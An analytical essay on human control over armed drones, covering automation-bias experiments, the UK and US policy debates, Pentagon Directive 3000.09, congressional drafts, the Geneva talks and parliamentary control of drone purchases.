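Drones also differ from cruise missiles in the scale of their use. If one in a hundred attacks that could not be called off after launch harmed a bystander, 50 cruise missiles would cause an average of 0.5 such incidents, while 5,000 drones would cause 50. But each drone has a much smaller warhead, so the total number of victims would not necessarily be larger.

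The effect on civilians of banning drones that operators cannot recall also depends on what weapon replaces them. A drone with a camera might break off its attack when people appear, which an artillery shell cannot do. If the ban led an army to fire more shells into the same village, civilians could be worse off. A ministry that uses this argument should be able to show in trials how often its drones break off attacks.

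### The British debate

In May 2026, British defence officials were considering whether people must always choose the targets. Carns told the Financial Times that month that he always says there must be a human in the loop, but that the armed forces need "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required". He insisted this was consistent with existing policy.

He had a point, since the policy lets people exercise control by setting parameters in advance. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told the newspaper that removing people from targeting decisions could put significant pressure on the legal rules about responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians.

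The newspaper also reported a possible example of the danger. Stray Ukrainian drones had hit the Latvian oil depot that month, and Western officials said the Latvian military had discussed whether Russian jamming had caused the drones to lock on to the wrong oil facility by themselves. That explanation is only a theory. Ukraine blamed Russian interference for the strike, and on either account no commander intended the drones to hit Latvia.

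David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, gave the most detailed argument for relaxing human approval. In 2014 he chaired a University of Birmingham commission that concluded that programmers could not make autonomous weapons for ground operations comply with the Geneva Conventions. In *Drones are here to stay but the government must do more*, he also called on Britain to take a clear diplomatic position against developing them.

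Omand now thinks it should be possible to train AI to act ethically in war. He explains why he changed his mind in Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, based on a talk he gave in June 2026. He argues that AI has improved greatly since 2014 and that attacks by hypersonic missiles or drone swarms can leave people no time to decide. He concludes that people should set rules in advance, supervise the system and step in when something goes wrong. He expects Russia and China to use autonomous weapons and sees no realistic chance of a treaty banning them.

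Under Omand's proposal, commanders would give weights to factors such as the military value of a target, confidence in its identification and the expected number of civilian casualties. Vesti.bg reports that he told the Guardian there could be six such variables and that commanders should be able to adjust them for each operation. The system would log its calculations. If it made a mistake, investigators could examine the weights, and the commander who had set them would be accountable.

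A simple version shows both the appeal and the difficulty. Suppose the software multiplies a target's military value, *V*, by the probability, *p*, that it has identified the target correctly. It then subtracts the expected number of civilian deaths, *c*, multiplied by a weight, *w*, and attacks if the result is above zero:

*pV − wc > 0*

With *p* = 0.9, *V* = 10, *w* = 20 and *c* = 0.3, the result is 3, so the drone attacks. If the true value of *c* is 1 because the camera missed people inside a house, the correct result is −11. The log would record the calculation, including the wrong estimate, and investigators could use it to see why the drone attacked, but only after the attack had killed the people in the house.

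The formula would also let a high military value make up for a weak identification. With *V* = 100 and no expected civilian deaths, the drone would attack even if *p* were only 0.5. Under the law of war, an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, however valuable it is. Designers could add a minimum value for *p*, but each such fix depends on the software estimating that probability correctly in conditions they may not have tested.

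Chris Cole, director of the campaign group Drone Wars UK, called Omand's position ridiculous and dangerous. He said that AI only processes data and cannot judge whether civilian deaths are proportionate to a military gain. This does not fully answer Omand, who says that machines are not moral agents and that people would make the moral judgments in advance. The harder problem is whether anyone can make those judgments well without yet knowing the situation.

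Omand's argument from speed fits some weapons better than others. In his own example, a warship under attack by a swarm may have only seconds to respond. A drone searching for a tank usually has more time, and the attacker chooses when to send it. Omand has also held senior posts at defence companies and advises an investment firm that backs cybersecurity companies, according to Vesti.bg, though these ties do not make his reasoning wrong.

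Britain has since changed government but kept its official wording. In a parliamentary reply reported in UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, the minister Luke Pollard again promised context-appropriate human involvement. According to *The UK’s Drones Won’t Always Ask Permission to Fire*, on the aviation blog MiGFlug, at least some weapons under Britain's 2026 defence investment plan will select targets without a person authorising each strike. If so, Britain would be making the change Carns described without giving up its standard.

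### When people trust a machine too much

Even the strictest of these standards achieves little if operators approve whatever the software suggests. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. An operator can make an error of commission by following wrong advice, or an error of omission by failing to act because the machine gave no warning. People can also reject good advice from software, a tendency researchers call "algorithm aversion".

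In 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet after the system mistook it for a missile that homes in on radars. Only the final decision to launch required a person, according to E-International Relations. The operators were in the loop but lacked the information they needed to doubt the system. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the Patriots had too much autonomy.

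Patriots mistakenly shot down two aircraft that year, including the Tornado, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a chain of failures by both machines and people. The system misidentified the aircraft, and the units habitually relied on its automatic settings. Better judgment by one operator might have prevented a launch, but the army had made that judgment difficult.

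The opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's correct output, can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. People can also misread a scene without any advice from software, as American forces did in Kabul in 2021.

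In a more recent case, the US struck a school during the war with Iran. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, and the people who checked it missed the error, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). The strike allegedly relied on outdated data. If the people checking the target used the same data, requiring more people to approve it would have helped little.

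### An experiment with 9,000 people

Accidents show that automation bias can kill, but they do not show how common it is. To study how common it is, Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's.

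Participants first did five practice rounds without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. In each of the ten test rounds that followed, they had either ten or seven seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the source as either thoroughly tested and trained or still in testing and training, and chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

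Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer, compared with 25 percent for people with some and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge can make people overconfident in AI.

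This curve shows how often people changed their minds, including when the advice was right, so it measures reliance on AI and only partly automation bias. Its top end is also uncertain, because only 25 participants answered both of the researchers' factual questions about AI correctly.

The participants also did little better than chance at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, where guessing would give 2.5. Someone who can hardly tell the aircraft apart has good reason to accept advice from a system that is supposedly well tested. A trained drone operator should be in a better position to disagree.

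Gbele said that people rely much more readily on information from a machine than from a person, according to the Czech news site e15's *Německá armáda testuje zbraně řízené umělou inteligencí*. The experiment only partly supports this. People followed AI more often than a human analyst when the adviser was still in training, but they followed the human more often when the adviser was well trained.

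### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were no older than 25. The accuracy results cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice.

| Result | General public | Cadets |
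|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all rounds counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed AI when its advice was wrong, adjusted estimate | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of all rounds counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice, even after the researchers adjusted for their better practice scores. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was not, while the young adults in the public sample did so almost equally often in both cases. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but their experiment cannot show this. The cadets' background in AI did not explain it, since people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice.

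The figures for rejecting correct advice probably overstate algorithm aversion. The researchers write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But they report 516 such rounds for the cadets, almost exactly the number expected if they had counted every easier round with AI advice. If they did, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The results for following wrong advice do not have this problem, because they include only people who changed their answer.

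An 8 percent error rate would still be serious in combat. If software proposed 100 wrong targets and operators made mistakes as often as the cadets, they would approve about eight. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the cadets were not drone operators, nobody's life was at stake, and they received a little course credit for a survey that usually took 12 minutes.

The study may also have made participants look more independent than real operators are, because they identified the aircraft themselves before seeing any advice. An HX-2 operator sees the software's suggestion first and so has no answer of their own to defend.

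The experiment with the cadets also measured only errors of commission. It did not test whether supervisors notice a problem without a prompt, which is the main task of a human on the loop. According to Omand and the Pentagon's revised doctrine, humans will have this role in more attacks. The best available experiment with military participants therefore provides little evidence about the kind of supervision that armed forces are moving towards.

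### Workload, time and many drones

Consistently accurate software can make supervision harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If a program is wrong once in 1,000 suggestions and an operator checks 20 a day, the operator will see one error every 50 days on average. Staying alert for that long is difficult when every check confirms that the program was right.

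Short deadlines leave less time to look for reasons against an attack. Sauer, in Head Topics, criticises Israel's use of Lavender, a system that suggested suspected fighters as targets in Gaza, because people had only a few seconds to approve dozens of targets. Israel says a person always makes the final decision. Kahn and colleagues believe early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. On their account, commanders made the important decision when they set that threshold, before any operator saw a name.

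Armed forces also buy AI to reduce the number of people they need. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American unit with 20 people and the Maven Smart System, which helps to find and select targets, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. Software can safely do some of the work the earlier staff did, but fewer people are left to notice errors, and each has more targets to check.

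The same problem arises when one person supervises many drones. Suppose an operator has 12 drones, each drone sends a request for a decision every five minutes, and a proper check takes 20 seconds. The operator is then busy for four of every five minutes. If the requests arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 40 seconds before the operator looks at one. A drone flying at 220 kilometres per hour covers about 2.4 kilometres in that time. With 15 drones, the operator has no spare time, and any further requests pile up.

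When an operator has too many requests to review, drones with a human in the loop become less effective, because they do not attack without approval and some targets escape. Drones with a human on the loop become more dangerous, because the attacks go ahead without review. E-International Relations doubts that a person can meaningfully supervise the Russian S-400 air-defence system, which can reportedly track more than 300 targets and attack more than 36 at once.

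### What helps operators judge well

Kahn and colleagues conclude from a 2025 research review by Romeo and Conti that the best-supported design measures make operators think about a system's suggestion and check it against independent information. For a drone, this could mean showing the operator a wider view of the area, the time of the last clear image and data from a second sensor that the recognition software did not use. A confirmation button alone gives the operator no information to check the suggestion against.

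Explaining the software's reasoning does not always help. According to the same review, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An operator with ten seconds to decide may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of quality.

Practice with immediate feedback is promising. In the experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, people who got no practice rounds right changed their answer after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right. The best performers also paid more attention to whether the AI had been well tested. But the researchers did not assign people different amounts of practice, so skill at the task may explain the result better than practice does.

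Honest information about testing may also help, since the cadets changed their answers more often for well-tested systems. For this to work in service, operators need error rates measured in conditions like their own. An error rate measured in clear weather on an empty training ground could lead them to trust the software too much in fog or in a town.

General training in AI is harder to assess. More than 50 states have endorsed a political declaration that calls for people who use military AI to learn its limits and the risk of automation bias. The nine-country experiment suggests that a short course that gives people only a little knowledge could increase overconfidence. No experiment described here compared trained and untrained drone operators on the same system.

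An army could measure how often operators approve false targets by inserting some into exercises without telling them, as airport security services do when they add images of weapons to X-ray scans. It could vary the number of drones per operator and the time for each decision to see how each affects the error rate. A parliamentary committee could ask for these results before it accepts that a person controls the weapon, and a ministry could use them to set a maximum number of drones per operator.

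## How rules are set while drones are developed

A ministry can set many limits before a drone flies a mission, such as a maximum number of drones per operator. During development, engineers also decide whether the drone can receive an order to abort, what it records about its choice of target, and how it behaves without a communications link. Changing these features after an army has bought thousands of drones is expensive and sometimes impossible.

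### The checks on a new weapon

Development of a new armed drone usually begins with research funding, and the government or international fund providing it can set conditions. The armed forces then write design requirements, which list what the drone must be able to do. Testers evaluate prototypes and later the finished weapon. Government lawyers assess whether using it would be legal, and some weapons also need approval from senior officials.

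| Check | Who decides | What the public learns | Can a legislature stop the project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Legislature approves the budget; officials choose the projects | Budgets and funding rules, except for secret programmes | Yes, by refusing money or attaching conditions |
| Design requirements | Defence ministry and armed forces | General rules, rarely the requirements for one weapon | Yes, by writing requirements into law |
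| Testing | Testers in the armed forces or the ministry | Often only that a weapon passed | Indirectly, by making money depend on the results |
| Weapons review | Government lawyers | Usually nothing | Not through the review itself |
| Senior approval (United States) | Pentagon officials | The procedure, but no decisions on particular weapons | Only by cutting funds or changing the law |

A legislature that controls the budget can cancel almost any drone it knows about. But if members want the drone and object only to one function, such as attacking after the link to its operator has failed, they have to write a limit into law or persuade the ministry to require one. Conditions on public research money also don't apply when a company develops a drone with private money and offers the finished product.

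### Conditions on European research money

The European Defence Fund pays for joint military research and development in the European Union. Its regulation, which the European Parliament and the member governments adopted in 2021, bars it from supporting lethal autonomous weapons that lack "the possibility for meaningful human control" over selecting and attacking targets in strikes against humans. It can still fund early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

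The wording is open to interpretation. A drone that can work with or without an operator's approval arguably allows for human control, even if a commander later chooses the autonomous mode. The phrase about strikes against humans doesn't make clear whether the ban covers a drone that hunts tanks, which have people inside. The regulation doesn't define meaningful human control, so officials assessing applications have to decide what it means for a drone that loses its link.

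The exclusion covers only this fund, so a member state can still pay for the same weapon from its own budget. But the rule is public and legally binding, and the European Commission, which runs the fund, cannot drop it without the approval of the Parliament and the governments.

### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires any member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but Pentagon policy also requires a legal review.

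The protocol does not specify who must carry out the review. Governments usually give the task to their own lawyers, often in the ministry that wants the weapon. The protocol also does not require states to publish the result, so a parliament may never learn about any doubts the lawyers had.

The words "some or all circumstances" matter for drones that can attack without a link to an operator. Lawyers might find that a drone searching for tanks is lawful over an empty desert but not over a road that refugees are using, and approve it with limits on where commanders may send it. They need error rates from trials in which the drone had no link to write such limits.

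Software updates raise a further problem because the duty of legal review covers new weapons, and each state decides for itself when a changed weapon counts as new. A fix to the video display hardly needs a review, but an update that lets the drone finish an attack without its operator changes what lawyers approved, even though the aircraft looks the same.

In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed a memo on counter-drone weapons that shortens some Pentagon reviews, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Lawyers should finish their review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Officials must sign an explanation if they reject a request. When tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim approvals while the paperwork continues.

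There is a good case for speed, since soldiers without a defence against drones may die while they wait. Ten days may also be enough to review a simple jammer, but an interceptor that chooses its own targets would be much harder to review in that time, because lawyers would have to understand its software and how it was tested. The memo does not cover attack drones, but the same pressure for speed applies to them.

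### Which weapons the American directive covers

The Pentagon's main rules for autonomy in weapons are in Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then the deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A revision in January 2023 lengthened it from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but experts told Breaking Defense that it imposed no major new limits. Congress did not vote on either version, and the Pentagon can replace the directive without congressional approval.

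The directive classifies weapons as semi-autonomous or autonomous according to who selects the targets, and this classification also determines which weapons need approval from senior officials. It calls an autonomous weapon "operator-supervised" if an operator can watch it and stop it before it does unacceptable damage. Operator-supervised weapons can be exempt from the senior review.

Formal development of an autonomous weapon requires approval from the US under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The weapon needs a second approval before the armed forces field it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgment, and that the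 weapon will stay within its limits of time and area or stop. They also examine its safeguards against failure and tampering, the plans for testing it and the legal review.

The directive exempts four groups of weapons from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select only objects and not people;
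- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects;
- autonomous weapons that act on objects without lethal or physical force, for example by jamming them.

The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review.

The first exemption matters most for semi-automated drones. A loitering munition that follows a vehicle an operator has marked needs no senior review, even though nobody can stop it once the link fails. The exemption is reasonable if the drone hits the vehicle a few seconds later, but it becomes harder to defend as the time between the operator's choice and the impact grows. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon sets no limit on that time.

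*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) gives an example of how the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be unclear. Aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The commander selected that formation, which suggests that the drones are semi-autonomous, but they have to search for single tanks and guess which ones belonged to it. If they attack the wrong vehicles, it is unclear whether the commander is responsible.

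Outsiders cannot see how the Pentagon decides such cases. A spokesperson said the department could not comment on individual weapon reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Tan notes that nobody has reported American forces deploying a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but that the Pentagon has not directly ruled it out.

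### Pressure to rewrite the directive

On 19 May 2026 Joni Ernst, the Republican chair of a Senate subcommittee, questioned the Pentagon about its rapid expansion of autonomous weapons. She said the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, whose office reviews weapons under the directive, replied that it "absolutely needs updating", The Cipher Brief reports.

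Michael cited lessons from the war with Iran and what adversaries can now do. His examples were machines that look for mines in the Strait of Hormuz and interceptors in space that would have about 90 seconds to hit a Chinese missile after launch. These examples support faster rules for weapons that attack objects at sea or in space, but not for drones over villages.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) followed on 5 June. President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. A single sentence in the document cancelled the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance based on it. The document also announced a classified annex.

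The memorandum's requirement that AI be "controllable" could limit drones that attack without a link to their operators. It defines controllable AI as AI whose operation and results people can monitor, and which they can correct when necessary. Nobody can do that during an attack by a drone that has lost contact. The Pentagon could still argue that commanders meet the requirement by studying the result afterwards and changing the settings for the next flight, though this would not help the people near the first target.

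Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Hegseth in a June letter that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. He had received no reply about a week later, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

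The directive lets officials approve autonomous weapons and does not require a person to approve every attack. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", which is a poor description of the text.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. No public report of a new directive seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest that citizens can read. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a new version without announcing it.

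Tan wants the Pentagon to specify how narrow a "specific target group" must be. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that the directive should also cover software that chooses targets for many drones at once. If such software sends each drone to a particular vehicle, the drone may only carry out instructions, while a computer elsewhere chooses whom to attack.

Bondar and Mande would count any software agent that can select and engage targets as an autonomous weapon. They also want the Pentagon to start experimenting with autonomy immediately, so they don't intend the definition to slow it down. A drawback of such a wide definition is that reviewers would have to distinguish software that selects a target from software that only recommends one. The findings on automation bias make that distinction less reassuring, because people tend to defer to software's recommendations.

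### A doctrine that changed out of sight

The Pentagon can change a rule without public notice, as it did when it revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. Commanders use doctrine to plan and carry out operations, so it influences what they ask designers to build. Bloomberg revealed the new text in June, after a Senate committee had finished drafting its own rules for autonomous weapons. Some committee members may have seen the doctrine in confidence, but the public could not compare it with the committee's rules before then.

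A spokesperson for the Joint Staff called the revisions "significant", according to the Bloomberg report in NDTV. The text warns against relying too much on AI and says that the technology needs clear ethical guidelines, but contains none. The military has not released the previous version, from September 2024, either.

The new chapter describes a future in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. It is therefore weaker than an order, and the doctrine does not permit any weapon that the directive forbids. The chapter can still have a large effect over several years. If officers learn that AI will start attacks, they will ask for drones that can do so, and a reviewer may then treat an autonomous mode as an ordinary requirement.

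Suppliers can also limit how the military uses their software. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered companies selling AI to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of it. The AI company Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the Pentagon's response as unprecedented coercive actions. The Cipher Brief reports that the White House later overruled the Pentagon and dropped the "any lawful use" wording from one contract with an intelligence agency.

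Anthropic's managers are unelected, so their terms are a weak substitute for democratic control. But if suppliers have to accept every lawful use, any limits have to come from the law, and the American rule on human judgment in the use of weapons is in a directive that officials can rewrite.

### What the Senate committee proposed

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft that would put such limits into law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. Most of the language came from a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee also took substantial parts of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

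According to Liang, the draft would require autonomous weapons to have:

- supervision by human operators, with enough data for them to monitor the weapon;
- a way for people to intervene or end an attack;
- fail-safe mechanisms that let a person take manual control;
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of a target.

The draft would also make the directive's review process a legal requirement. It would forbid using AI or autonomous weapons to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee still urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology.

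Several of these requirements are difficult to apply when a drone loses contact with its operator. The duty to provide a means of ending an attack could mean that the drone needs an abort function that works while it has contact or, more strictly, that a drone nobody can reach must abort by itself. The first reading would leave current practice mostly unchanged, while the second would rule out most autonomous attacks under heavy jamming. If Congress does not specify which reading it intends, the Pentagon's lawyers will choose.

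Keeping records is also difficult because a loitering munition destroys its computer when it strikes. The drone can send its data to the ground station while the link works. If the link fails before the software selects a target, people have the least control over the attack, and investigators would also know the least about it unless the drone carries a recorder that can survive the explosion.

The draft would have the Pentagon's office for operational testing check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions and against enemies who adapt. Yet in the same year, the Pentagon asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. Even if lawmakers write excellent test criteria into law, the tests could be poor if too few people are left to run them.

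Under the committee's text, the Pentagon would also keep a repository of incidents, including failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Recording near misses is useful because they happen more often than deaths, so a pattern can appear before anyone is killed. The repository's value for democratic control would depend on whether congressional committees could read the entries.

Schiff, another Democratic senator, proposed a bill that goes further in one respect. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) would also set design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous weapons, including loitering munitions that follow a marked target, which the directive's senior review does not cover.

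### The House text and the fate of both drafts

The House of Representatives' version would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave the details to the department. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, from development through operation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House subcommittee also took up AI that influences planning, target development and recommendations to attack. Such AI is close to the software that Bondar and Mande want the directive to cover.

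The House and Senate texts differ mainly in who could later remove a limit. Under the House text, the Pentagon would write the rules and could rewrite them the following year. Under the Senate text, only Congress could abolish the duty to provide a way to stop an attack. Because a law about technology ages quickly and takes years to correct, supporters of the House approach have a strong argument against fixing an error rate or a type of sensor in law. Their argument is weak when applied to requirements for records and a way to stop an attack.

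Congress had passed neither version into law by early December 2026. The House approved its bill on 22 July. A Senate motion to begin debate got 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 it needed, and the Senate had not returned to the bill by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Committee staff were negotiating a compromise. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle the act and the defence spending bill at the same time. A dispute about money could therefore also delay the weapons rules.

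If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both drafts expire. The Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Reed, who helped write the control requirements, is in line to chair the Senate committee. He would then be in charge of the next draft, although President Trump could still veto the result.

In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes, but creating a full command of this kind requires an act of Congress. Support for the command in the defence act looked doubtful in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

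The officials in charge of the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to start work by October 2027, have planned for Congress refusing to legislate for it. In a memo of 30 November, quoted by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, they write that without legislation the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The secretary, Pete Hegseth, can only delegate powers he already has, so Congress would keep some influence. But members will find it harder to refuse if the staff and programmes have already moved by the time they vote.

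### The Geneva talks

An international treaty could limit what designers build in many countries at once. In November 2026 the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva and agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews.

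Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate negotiations, which 163 states had supported in a resolution a month earlier. The committee wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

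The United States and Russia have long opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Both argue that existing international law covers these weapons, and the United States has preferred voluntary principles. Since members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, either government can block a binding text there. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably not take part.

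Compliance with the treaty would be very hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs an operator's approval to attack may look the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can remove that requirement overnight. A government that kept the rules would have to trust that its rivals did too. Even so, whatever Russia did, a treaty could give courts and parliaments in member states a standard for judging their own armed forces.

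The legal form also affects how much say parliaments have. A binding treaty normally needs their consent, and in the United States it needs two-thirds of the Senate. A government can usually endorse a voluntary text without a parliamentary vote. The content is also uncertain. In September, states agreed on a description from which negotiators had removed design and development. If the experts build on it, the new instrument may have little effect before a weapon is ready for use.

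### Control beyond the operator

Most of these rules treat human control as a commander's or operator's control over a weapon. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, argues that human control must extend from military operations to democratic governance. An operator can use only the controls that designers have provided, under rules that someone else has written. An abort button for the operator does not give the public a say in whether the army should have a drone that can attack when the button no longer works.

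The targeting doctrine supports this argument. In it, officials changed the expected role of people in future attacks, and every operator could have followed it without voters knowing it existed.

One answer to Suchman is in the White House memorandum, which describes an unbroken chain of accountability from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out a mission. On this view, rules that the defence secretary approves are already under democratic control, because Americans elect the president who appoints the secretary. The chain does let voters replace the president. But an election every four years is a poor check on a rule that voters have not seen, and it gives Congress no part in writing the rule.

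Democratic governance also does not guarantee strict limits. A legislature may prefer more autonomy in weapons, as the Senate committee partly did, and the people most likely to die in a drone strike usually cannot vote in the country that launches it. Suchman's argument is therefore stronger on who should set the limits than on how strict they should be. Protecting foreign civilians still requires international law.

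A legislature could exercise democratic control over armed drones without designing weapons or approving every update. It could require the ministry to publish unclassified doctrine before it takes effect and to report each waiver of a senior review in confidence. It could also require a vote of its own before development begins on any drone that may select a target after losing its communications link. The vote would come early enough for engineers to build any limit the legislature set into the drone, and members would not need to understand the source code.

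## How parliaments control the purchase of armed drones

A legislature that set no limits on a drone during its development can still set them when the armed forces ask for money to buy it. Members can decide how much the ministry spends, how many drones it orders and when it must ask for more money. Software is harder to control this way, because the manufacturer can change it after the vote.

### Tools for controlling a purchase

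The basic tool is the appropriation, a law that lets the government spend up to a certain sum for a stated purpose. Some parliaments also vote on individual contracts.

| Tool | What members decide | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | How much the government may spend, and on what | Which drone the ministry buys, if the purpose is broad |
| Approval threshold | Whether a contract above a set value goes ahead | Contracts and software updates below that value |
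| Cap | How much the ministry may order before it must ask again | What the drones it has already ordered can do |
| Reporting duty | What the ministry must tell members, and when | Whether anything happens if the report is bad |
| Refusal | Whether the purchase happens at all | What the ministry should buy instead |

In Germany, the finance ministry submits each defence contract worth more than €25 million to the Bundestag's budget committee. The committee had seven such submissions on its agenda on 4 November 2026, according to CPM Defence Network's *Bundeswehr* (2026). It approved six projects that day and released almost €1.5 billion (hartpunkt's *1,5 Milliarden Euro* (2026)). In the year when Germany bought the Arrow missile-defence system, the defence ministry presented at least 40 submissions worth more than €26 billion, an average of about €650 million each, according to the ministry's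 website (BMVg). That many submissions leave members little time to study the software in any one weapon.

The committee sometimes blocks purchases. In February 2026 it stopped a contract for a laser weapon from Rheinmetall and MBDA because members wanted the ministry to look at more suppliers. taz's *Bundeswehr entscheidet über Drohnen* reports that Germany planned to pay €462 million for a 60-kilowatt demonstrator, while the Netherlands had bought a 100-kilowatt one for €190 million. Per kilowatt, the German laser would have cost about four times as much. Members could see this price difference without any knowledge of lasers, but they would find it much harder to compare how two drones behave when they lose their communication links.

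The committee can push the ministry to buy weapons as well as restrain it. According to Calibre Defence, it had "ordered" the purchase that led to Germany's first strike drones, and wanted the drones in 2025.

### The Heron TP

Germany's earlier dispute over armed drones shows how a parliament can use a purchase to control what a drone does. The defence ministry wanted to lease five Heron TP drones from Israel. In 2017 the budget committee rejected the lease because the drones could carry weapons, which Social Democratic members were sceptical about. In February 2018 the governing coalition agreed to the lease but put the weapons on hold until the government had answered lawmakers' concerns (Cvijic, Klingenberg and colleagues, 2019, in *Armed Drones in Europe*). In its coalition agreement, it also promised to study the legal, security and ethical questions carefully before Germany bought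 any "qualitatively new weapons systems".

The compromise worked because an aircraft and its missiles are separate. Parliament could give the Bundeswehr a reconnaissance drone and decide later whether to arm it. Nobody could arm the drone without buying and fitting weapons, which members would have noticed.

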